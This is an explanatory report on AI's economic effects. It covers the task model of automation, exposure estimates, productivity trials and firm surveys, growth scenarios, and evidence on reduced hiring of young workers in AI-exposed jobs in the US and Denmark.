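# Addressing economic disruption from AI: labor markets, inequality and growth

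## What is the fifth hard problem, and why can automation either destroy or create work?

Economic disruption from artificial intelligence (AI) refers to the changes that AI may bring to employment, pay, the division of income and economic growth. It is the fifth of ten "hard problems" on the agenda of AI2050, a philanthropic program. Eric and Wendy Schmidt have committed $125 million to the program over five years, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024). The program starts from a thought experiment in which it is 2050, AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and someone asks which problems people had to solve to get there.

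James Manyika, who co-chairs AI2050 with Eric Schmidt, last updated his *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* in June 2023. The fifth entry reads "Solved the economic challenges and opportunities resulting from AI and its related technologies." Its examples range from the future of work and economic inclusion to competition between firms and the ownership of creative content. Manyika is particularly concerned about countries, communities and people "who are not leading the development or direct use of AI." He counts the problem as solved if society stays well ahead of the difficulties while AI keeps advancing, so it has no fixed end point.

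Leech and colleagues surveyed research on all ten problems and broke the fifth into three parts: predicting AI's effect on economic growth, predicting its effect on the labor market and inequality, and finding policies that improve the outcome. Their growth scenarios range from a slump to explosive growth, and their policy ideas from hiring incentives to a universal basic income. Their stated cut-off for the literature is January 2023, although they cite some later papers. ChatGPT was then about two months old, so nearly everything economists have measured about generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images on request) came after the survey. The question behind all three parts, whether people will still have enough paid work when machines take over some of it, is less dated.

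### Keynes and the 1966 commission

The survey opens with two old answers. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave one in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written at the start of the Great Depression. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. (Leech and colleagues give the target year as 2000, but it should be 2030.) By then, he argued, people might work only fifteen hours a week, mainly to share the remaining work among people who would feel lost without any. He also warned of "technological unemployment," which arises when ways of saving labor spread faster than new uses for it, but he considered it a temporary maladjustment.

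According to Leech and colleagues, working hours have fallen by only about 25 percent since Keynes wrote, less than he predicted, partly because consumers came to expect more. Keynes anticipated this possibility when he distinguished the needs that people feel whatever their neighbors have from the desire to outdo their neighbors, which may have no limit. If wants keep growing, people use the gains from technology to consume more goods rather than to take more free time, and someone still has to work to produce those goods.

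The US National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress took a similar position in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Congress created the commission in 1964, after a decade of persistent unemployment that many people blamed on machines. Its members, who included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM, concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." In other words, a machine can eliminate a particular job while still leaving other things that people want done and will pay for.

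Leech and colleagues object that this line, popular with supporters of automation, assumes that new jobs appear as fast as old ones disappear. The slogan does assume this, but the objection is a little unfair to the commission, which had spelled out what that requires. When output per hour rises, the same output takes fewer hours of work, and the labor force also grows each year. Unemployment therefore stays level only if total output grows as fast as productivity and the labor force combined, less any fall in hours per worker.

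Between 1953 and 1960, US output grew by 2.4 percent a year, down from 5.2 percent in the previous six years, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. Growth then picked up to more than 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. The commission inferred that weak demand, not faster technical progress, had caused the earlier rise in unemployment. It called keeping demand up a "continuous obligation of economic policy."

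Even if total employment holds steady, automation can do a good deal of harm. US coal-mining employment fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and the commission cited Appalachia as evidence of the country's failure to cope. The commission also looked only ten years ahead. According to Conversable Economist's blog post *Automation and job loss the fears of 1964* (2014), the slogan proved true of the 1960s, but whether it will stay true is controversial. One reason for doubt comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, quoted by Leech and colleagues, who argued that workers with only ordinary skills had never been worse placed because computers were acquiring those skills so fast.

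### The task model

Economists now mostly study this balance with the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's usual form. A firm has to complete a list of tasks to make each unit of its product. Within any task, people and machines are substitutes, and the firm uses whichever costs less. But the firm cannot skip one task by doing another better. A carmaker still has to fit brakes, however well it welds the chassis. When AI improves or gets cheaper, some tasks shift from people to machines and the rest stay with people.

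Automation directly reduces the demand for labor because each unit of output takes fewer hours of human work. This is called the displacement effect. Leech and colleagues list four forces that counteract it, taken from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The most familiar is the productivity effect, in which automation lowers costs and prices, people buy more, and firms need more labor for the tasks that machines don't do.

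A small example shows how much sales must grow to make up for the work that automation removes. Suppose a product needs 10 hours of labor at an hourly wage of 1, and its price equals its cost of 10. Selling 100 units provides 1,000 hours of work. Now AI takes over 2 of the 10 hours at half the cost of labor. The remaining 8 hours cost 8 and the AI costs 1, so the price falls to 9, and each unit needs only 8 hours of labor. If sales stay at 100 units, 200 hours of work are lost. To get back to 1,000 hours, the firm has to sell 125 units, which means a 10 percent price cut has to raise sales by 25 percent.

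Whether it can do so depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise for each 1 percent fall in price. With a constant elasticity *e*, sales grow by a factor of (10/9)^*e*. Setting that factor equal to 1.25 gives *e* = ln 1.25 / ln(10/9), or about 2.1. If the AI is free, the price falls to 8, the factor becomes (10/8)^*e*, and an elasticity of 1 is enough. If the AI saves only a tenth of the labor cost on the tasks it takes over, the price falls only to 9.8 and an elasticity of about 11 is needed.

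Hours of work in the example, starting from 1,000:

| Price elasticity of demand | AI costs 90% as much as labor | AI costs 50% as much | AI is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 816 | 889 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 833 | 988 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 850 | 1,097 | 1,563 |

The worst case for workers is therefore AI that is only slightly cheaper than they are. It removes as many hours of work from each unit as very good AI would, but buyers gain almost nothing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that Acemoglu and co-authors call this "so-so automation."

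The table covers a single industry, but the productivity effect can also work through others. Suppose the quantity sold does not change. Buyers then pay 900 instead of 1,000 and have 100 left over, while the owner of the AI takes in another 100. If they spend all 200 on things that people make by hand at the same wage, 200 hours of work reappear, as many as the industry lost, though in different jobs and perhaps in a different town. If the owner hoards the money, or the buyers spend theirs on things that machines make, some of the hours do not come back, which illustrates the commission's point about demand.

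Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018) also covers the other forces. One is the deepening of automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. In the example, this happens when AI goes from half price to free. The labor hours in each unit stay the same, but the price of each unit falls from 9 to 8, and the elasticity needed to keep everyone at work drops from 2.1 to 1. Another force is capital accumulation. Automation makes production more capital-intensive, so firms build up more equipment, which raises the demand for people in the tasks that complement it.

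The remaining force, new tasks, differs from the others because it puts hours back into production. If the maker in the example adds a two-hour task to each unit, such as fitting the product to the individual buyer, labor per unit returns to 10 hours. But buyers must think the improvement is worth paying for.

The difference matters for inequality. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation always reduces the labor share of value added, meaning the part that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, even where it raises productivity. They argue that new tasks always raise that share. In the case where 200 hours reappear elsewhere, everyone is back at work and wages still total 1,000, but the owner of the AI also receives 100, so the labor share has fallen from 100 percent to 91 percent. A country could keep full employment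 while a growing share of its income goes to the owners of the machines.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also tried to measure the balance from industry data. They attribute the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. If they are right, the balance had begun to shift against labor well before generative AI.

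In its basic form, the model compares the economy before and after a change but leaves out the transition. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most versions also assume full employment, so displaced workers move straight into other work, though perhaps at lower pay. In reality, displaced workers spend months searching, and their old skills may not fit the new openings.

### What exposure estimates can and cannot say

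To apply the task model, researchers need to know who does which tasks. In the United States, they mostly use O\*NET, a database that describes the content of each occupation. They combine it with a judgment about what AI can do to measure AI exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not any employer uses AI that way.

The most famous estimate of this kind, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), predates generative AI. Frey and Osborne picked 70 occupations they felt confident about and labeled each by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier to extend those judgments to all 702 occupations in their data, using nine O\*NET variables such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and knowledge of the fine arts. The classifier assigned each occupation a probability of automation. Occupations above 70 percent counted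 as high risk, and they employed 47 percent of US workers.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the occupations were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two," which is weaker than predicting that nearly half of all jobs will vanish. They considered only whether machines could replace workers in the jobs that existed in 2010, and did not try to forecast the future mix of occupations. In terms of the worked example, they asked whether a machine could take the hours, and left out the price cut, the extra sales and the new tasks. Their accuracy test is also limited. A classifier trained on half of the hand labels reproduced the other half well, which shows that the two researchers judged consistently but not that they judged correctly. They accepted that nobody can know whether a judgment was correct until the occupation has been through the change.

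Frey and Osborne's judgment about art has held up poorly. They treated creative intelligence as one of the last bottlenecks for machines and gave visual artists a 4 percent risk of automation in their appendix, as Leech and colleagues note. Image generators began to automate commercial art in 2022. According to Leech and colleagues, none of the classic automation studies predicted this, although one was published less than four years earlier.

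Language models also change how exposure to automation varies with pay. Frey and Osborne had found the highest risk in low-wage jobs that require little education. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate how well each occupation's tasks matched the abilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They found exposure at every wage level, and potentially more in better-paid jobs. About 80 percent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could see at least half affected.

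A job can be affected by AI without being replaced, however. In the worked example, AI takes over one-fifth of the work in every cell of the table, yet the result ranges from 800 to 1,563 hours. Exposure also doesn't show which tasks AI will take over. If it takes the simple parts of a job, the expertise that remains can become scarcer and better paid. If it takes the expert parts, more people can do the job and its pay may fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that exposure scores measure technical feasibility, while cost, law and custom determine whether and how fast employers adopt a tool.

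The same caution applies to comparisons between countries, which bear on AI2050's concern for those who do not lead in AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, against 0.4 percent in low-income ones. (Within high-income countries, the figure is 8.5 percent for women and 3.9 percent for men.) For a poor country, the low figure could mean losing fewer jobs or missing most of the productivity gains, and the exposure score alone is not enough to determine which.

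Exposure studies also cover only work that AI might take and almost none that it might create. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic research that systematically predicts new occupations. Exposure scores are more useful for sorting workers into groups, as researchers do in the payroll studies before checking what happened to each group's jobs.

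## How much does AI raise productivity and economic growth?

Exposure scores do not measure how much time or money AI saves, and AI that does not produce large savings is only "so-so automation." Researchers have measured the savings on single tasks, in firms and across the economy, and the gains are mostly smaller at the broader levels.

### Gains on single tasks

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, which predates ChatGPT. Some agents got the assistant months before others, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in output among agents who had it with the change among those still waiting for it.

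Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained about 30 percent, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The researchers think the model had picked up the habits of the best agents from past chats and passed them on to beginners. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six. (Employers have not rewarded beginners for this, since junior hiring in exposed jobs has fallen.)

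Early trials with programmers gave similar results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomized trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers who had a tool that completes code as they type finished 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers again gained more. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6 to 46 percent.

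METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then found the opposite. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do. For nearly every task, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed. Most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools in early 2025. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

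The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high quality standards, and only 44 percent of the programmers had used Cursor before. The result fits the support study, where AI helped experts least. The more lasting lesson is probably that people can badly misjudge their own gains from AI, which is a problem for any survey that relies on their estimates.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when programmers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run programs themselves. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18 percent for ten returning programmers and by 4 percent for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable because some of the keenest AI users refused to take part, and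 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger.

Even those tools are now about a year old. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6, released in February, achieved in eight. No group worked without AI, so the pilot shows how fast the tools are improving but not their total effect.

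Gains in speed also overstate gains in value. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

### From faster work to finished products

Code has to pass through several stages before anyone can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Commits, which are saved batches of changes, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete code. The increase reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work alone.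 Later stages gained much less:

| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output because AI can write more code than a task needs, but the drop from commits to releases is harder to dismiss. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps are worse or users take time to find them, and the data don't show which.

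The likely cause is a bottleneck. At each stage, people have to add their own effort, such as review and planning, and extra code is a poor substitute for it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25. At zero, the two inputs would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

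[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ = 0.25 gives ρ = −3. If θ is one-half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and even an infinite amount would raise it by only 26 percent. Once coding is twice as fast, better coding tools add little until review gets faster too.

This is too pessimistic in one respect, because people who write code faster can spend the time they save on review. METR (2026) uses a related formula that allows for this. With the same elasticity and half of working time spent on coding, tripling coding speed would raise total output by 55 percent, compared with 24 percent if nobody shifts their time. Unlimited coding speed would multiply output by about 2.5.

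*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) documents the bottleneck forming at one company. It analyzes records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, when they used Cursor and then Claude Code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

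Not all of that gain came from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own past and with coworkers in the same month, the gain fell to 1.46 times, their main estimate. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14 to 18 percent, with weak statistical support, though they probably understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and roughly doubled after nine months. In code repositories created before 2022, the average gain was 12 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 44 percent in newer ones. This may help explain why AI slowed down METR's experts, who worked on mature projects.

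The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as AI took over more of the reviewing. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not fall suddenly, but slower damage to the code could have gone unnoticed. He et al. treat the company as an upper bound because it did not limit spending on AI tools. In the data from Demirer et al., most of the gain in pull requests had disappeared by the release stage, so a firm that doubles its pull requests may sell little more.

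### The productivity paradox

Most firms do not make software, and their gains so far are small. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US finance executives around the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and staffing, then subtracted the staffing change from the revenue change. The difference implies that AI raised productivity by 0.6 percent in 2025, and the executives' forecasts imply a gain of 1.8 percent in 2026. When asked directly about output per worker in 2025, the executives reported larger gains of 1.7 percent at firms with fewer than 500 workers and 2.1 percent at bigger firms.

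Baslandze and colleagues call this gap a productivity paradox, in which people see a technology helping before the gains show up in the figures. They attribute it mainly to delay, since staff are still learning and better products take time to earn money. As evidence, they note that the gains executives reported for 2025 roughly match those implied for 2026. But the 2026 gains are forecasts by the same executives, and METR's first trial suggests another explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the median firm planned to spend only a few hundred dollars per employee on AI in 2026, so a large effect would have been surprising.

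The economist Robert Solow described the original productivity paradox in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after firms had invested heavily in computers and reorganized their work around them, and stayed higher for about a decade.

Electricity took even longer. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the historian Paul David recounts that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger savings came when each machine got its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow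 of work, which often required a new building.

AI may follow the same path, and the company that rebuilt its code review around AI has started on it. But today's gains would also be small if AI were never going to raise productivity much, so the history makes a delay plausible without showing that there is one.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu, whose work with Restrepo underlies the task model, used task-level evidence to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. His *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) relies on Hulten's theorem, under which, for small changes, the gain in TFP equals the share of the economy's tasks that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

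Acemoglu starts with exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which imply that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9 percent of the economy. He assumes that 23 percent of these tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years, based on an estimate for exposed computer-vision tasks. This gives 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6 percent of the economy.

To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averages the results of two experiments, the customer-support study and one on professional writing, and gets 27 percent of labor costs. Labor is a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowers the ten-year figure to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and some future uses will be harder.

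The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the inputs have aged. The 23 percent comes from computer-vision systems that firms often had to build for a particular use, whereas a general-purpose model can do many jobs as sold. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and the experiments tested GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT. The result is very sensitive to these inputs:

| Share of tasks affected | Saving on labor costs | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year (percentage points) |
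|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| 19.9% (all exposed tasks) | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3 |
| 19.9% | 50% | 5.3% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 50% | 10.7% | 1.0 |

The rows below Acemoglu's are illustrations, not forecasts, and the theorem becomes less reliable as the changes get larger. The software evidence also gives a reason to expect smaller gains, because a saving on one task may be worth little if the next task becomes a bottleneck. But Acemoglu's estimate looks more like a careful assessment of 2023 technology than an upper limit on what AI can do by the mid-2030s. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up science, which the most dramatic forecasts depend on.

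### Could growth keep accelerating?

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). The models they cover lead to four broad outcomes:

- Growth slows, for example because machines push down wages and workers can save and invest less.
- AI raises output once, after which growth returns to its old rate. Acemoglu's estimate is of this kind.
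- Growth settles at a permanently higher rate.
- Growth keeps accelerating. In the most extreme models, output becomes infinite in a finite time, which can't literally happen but shows how strong the feedback is.

Diminishing returns normally prevent growth from accelerating. If a country keeps adding machines but not workers, each new machine adds less output because there are fewer people to run it. If AI and robots could do all the work, this limit would disappear because machines could run and build other machines. Annual output would then be *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is the annual output per unit of *K*. If the country invests a share *s* of output and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, output grows at an annual rate of *sA* − δ.

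If *s* is 25 percent, *A* is one-third and δ is 5 percent, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year. If better technology doubles *A*, growth rises to 11.7 percent. In this economy, each invention raises the growth rate permanently, so steady technical progress is enough to make growth accelerate. If AI also replaces people in research, a larger economy can run more AI researchers, who raise *A* even faster.

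Some evidence for the research half of this loop comes from inside AI companies. After an 11-week study in 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also rests largely on tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

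The main objection is that the same bottleneck applies to the whole economy. If output depends on some tasks that AI can't do and nothing else can replace, even infinite output from the automated tasks gives a finite gain. An AI might design a thousand drugs in a day, but patients still have to take them for months before anyone knows whether they work. As automated goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending may also go to the slow work that people still do, just as food's share of household budgets fell when farming became more efficient.

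The disagreement is therefore about whether the last few essential tasks can be automated. In these models, output can still have a ceiling when 99 percent of essential tasks are automated, but may have none once all of them are. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year, but AI research is done mostly on computers, unlike much of the work in the economy.

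### What the US figures show so far

National statistics combine the effect of spending on data centers with the gains from using the AI that runs in them. Building data centers raises GDP even if nobody benefits from the AI. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the US buildout will cost an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroad boom cost.

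So far, AI investment has raised US GDP by much less than the amount invested. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy with and without the AI boom. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that data centers have raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the US imports most of the equipment. The estimate rises to 0.6 percent when it includes the accompanying stock market boom, which encourages people to spend. Neither estimate includes any productivity gain from using AI. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large."

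US productivity has grown fairly well, but AI accounts for little of the growth. In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to total growth of roughly 14 percent. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also consider the effect small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD is more negative, telling Yicai that productivity growth slowed in 2026 and that TFP had fallen.

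Furman's half point is a rough guess, but close to what Acemoglu expected from a whole decade. The two figures are not quite comparable, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. Furman thinks only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have yet to use it on any scale, and some are less productive for now because they pay people to experiment. On that view, AI could lift annual productivity growth from 1.5 percent to around 2.5 percent as the other firms catch up, but not to the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley expect.

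## Has AI cost people jobs or pay, and whose?

Researchers have found no broad job losses from AI in the United States, Denmark, France or Germany. They have found that young people are getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI, but they disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers compare exposed occupations with other occupations, while others compare employers that use AI with employers that don't.

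### The shortfall among young workers

The most current figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

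Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

This does not mean that 19 percent of young people lost their jobs. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms in November 2022, the numbers changed roughly as follows:

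| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All | 100 | 98 | −2% |

If the 57 exposed jobs had grown by 10 percent, there would have been 63 instead of 51, a shortfall of 12, but the total number of jobs fell by only 2. Some people who would have become programmers may have taken less exposed jobs instead. Each of them widens the gap by two, because exposed jobs lose one worker and less exposed jobs gain one. If both groups would otherwise have shrunk by 2 percent, five such people would account for the whole gap. That extreme case is unlikely, because young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew at about the same rate as older people's.

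The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left. Separations (layoffs and resignations) fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed. The people affected are therefore mostly applicants who were not hired, whom layoff counts do not include.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also analyzed how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for remote work and for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

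They still describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused, and they give three reasons for caution:

- **Earlier trends.** Exposed jobs for young people boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they have dropped about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only undid the boom.
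- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, however, if AI is best at replacing what people learn in college.
- **National surveys.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration.

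ADP, which supplied the data, also supports the Stanford lab where the researchers work. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than typical US firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to small companies that the data do not cover.

### Users and non-users in Denmark

If AI is causing the shortfall, it should be larger at firms that use AI. Denmark is a good place to check, because researchers there can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and teaching. The researchers then used records through December 2024 to compare chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

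Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than similar non-users, but they had done so before chatbots were released. After the release, their earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of daily users and of people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

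Early-career employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of early-career workers more than other workplaces did. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that, even allowing for the margin of error, adoption could explain a fall of at most 0.14 percentage points in that share, compared with an actual fall of about 0.6 points.

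The content of the work did change. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with active chatbot policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. This gives some support to the idea that automation creates tasks as well as removing them, though the survey cannot show whether the new tasks are worth much.

### A natural experiment with coding tools

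Firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. To address this problem, Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub when it launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for large companies in January 2023. Each firm had a regular contract review with GitHub, on a date fixed before the launch. Buying Copilot was easier at a review because the lawyers, security staff and budget holders were already meeting. Some firms therefore adopted it earlier because their reviews came sooner, rather than because of their hiring plans.

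A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6 percent lower. Only about one firm in five had adopted because of its review. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, those firms must have cut hiring by far more than 7.6 percent, which is the average across all reviewed firms. Dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption gives their response, which in quarterly data is a fall of 29 percent, from about 55 hires to 39.

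The 29 percent estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The 7.6 percent fall is statistically significant and depends on fewer assumptions. Two checks also support the design. Reviews before 2023 had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which would have fallen in a general hiring freeze.

The fall in hiring was mostly among junior software engineers. Firms whose review led them to adopt AI hired roughly 40 percent fewer of them. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not detectably change, but firms became choosier, hiring people who were about 1.3 years further past their degree and more often had a master's or doctorate. Separations (quits and layoffs) did not detectably rise.

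Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond had a fellowship from AI2050.

### Why the results conflict

Raymond and Dillon offer two reasons why earlier studies disagree. The first applies to studies that compare occupations, such as the ADP study. Technical hiring started to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's launch, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Comparing coders with other workers can therefore make that slump look like an effect of AI. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot explains 10 to 51 percent of the fall in technical hiring from 2022 to 2024. They reach the higher figure by assuming that firms that would have bought Copilot anyway responded as strongly as those that bought it because of a review.

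Their other reason is that firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in the 2021 boom, which can distort comparisons with non-adopters. A simple before-and-after comparison shows the adopters' technical hiring falling by 10 percent relative to non-adopters, but their technical workforce growing by 7 percent. A researcher could therefore use the same firms to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

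This criticism applies only partly to the Danish study. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for earlier trends, found that users' earnings were already growing slightly faster, and adjusted for it. Other differences between the studies may matter more. The Copilot study's drop of sixteen hires a quarter is only 0.2 percent of its average workforce, so an estimate of total hours with a 2 percent margin could easily miss it. The Danish margin for early-career jobs is much narrower, but it covers all 11 occupations together, and the estimates for software developers alone are imprecise.

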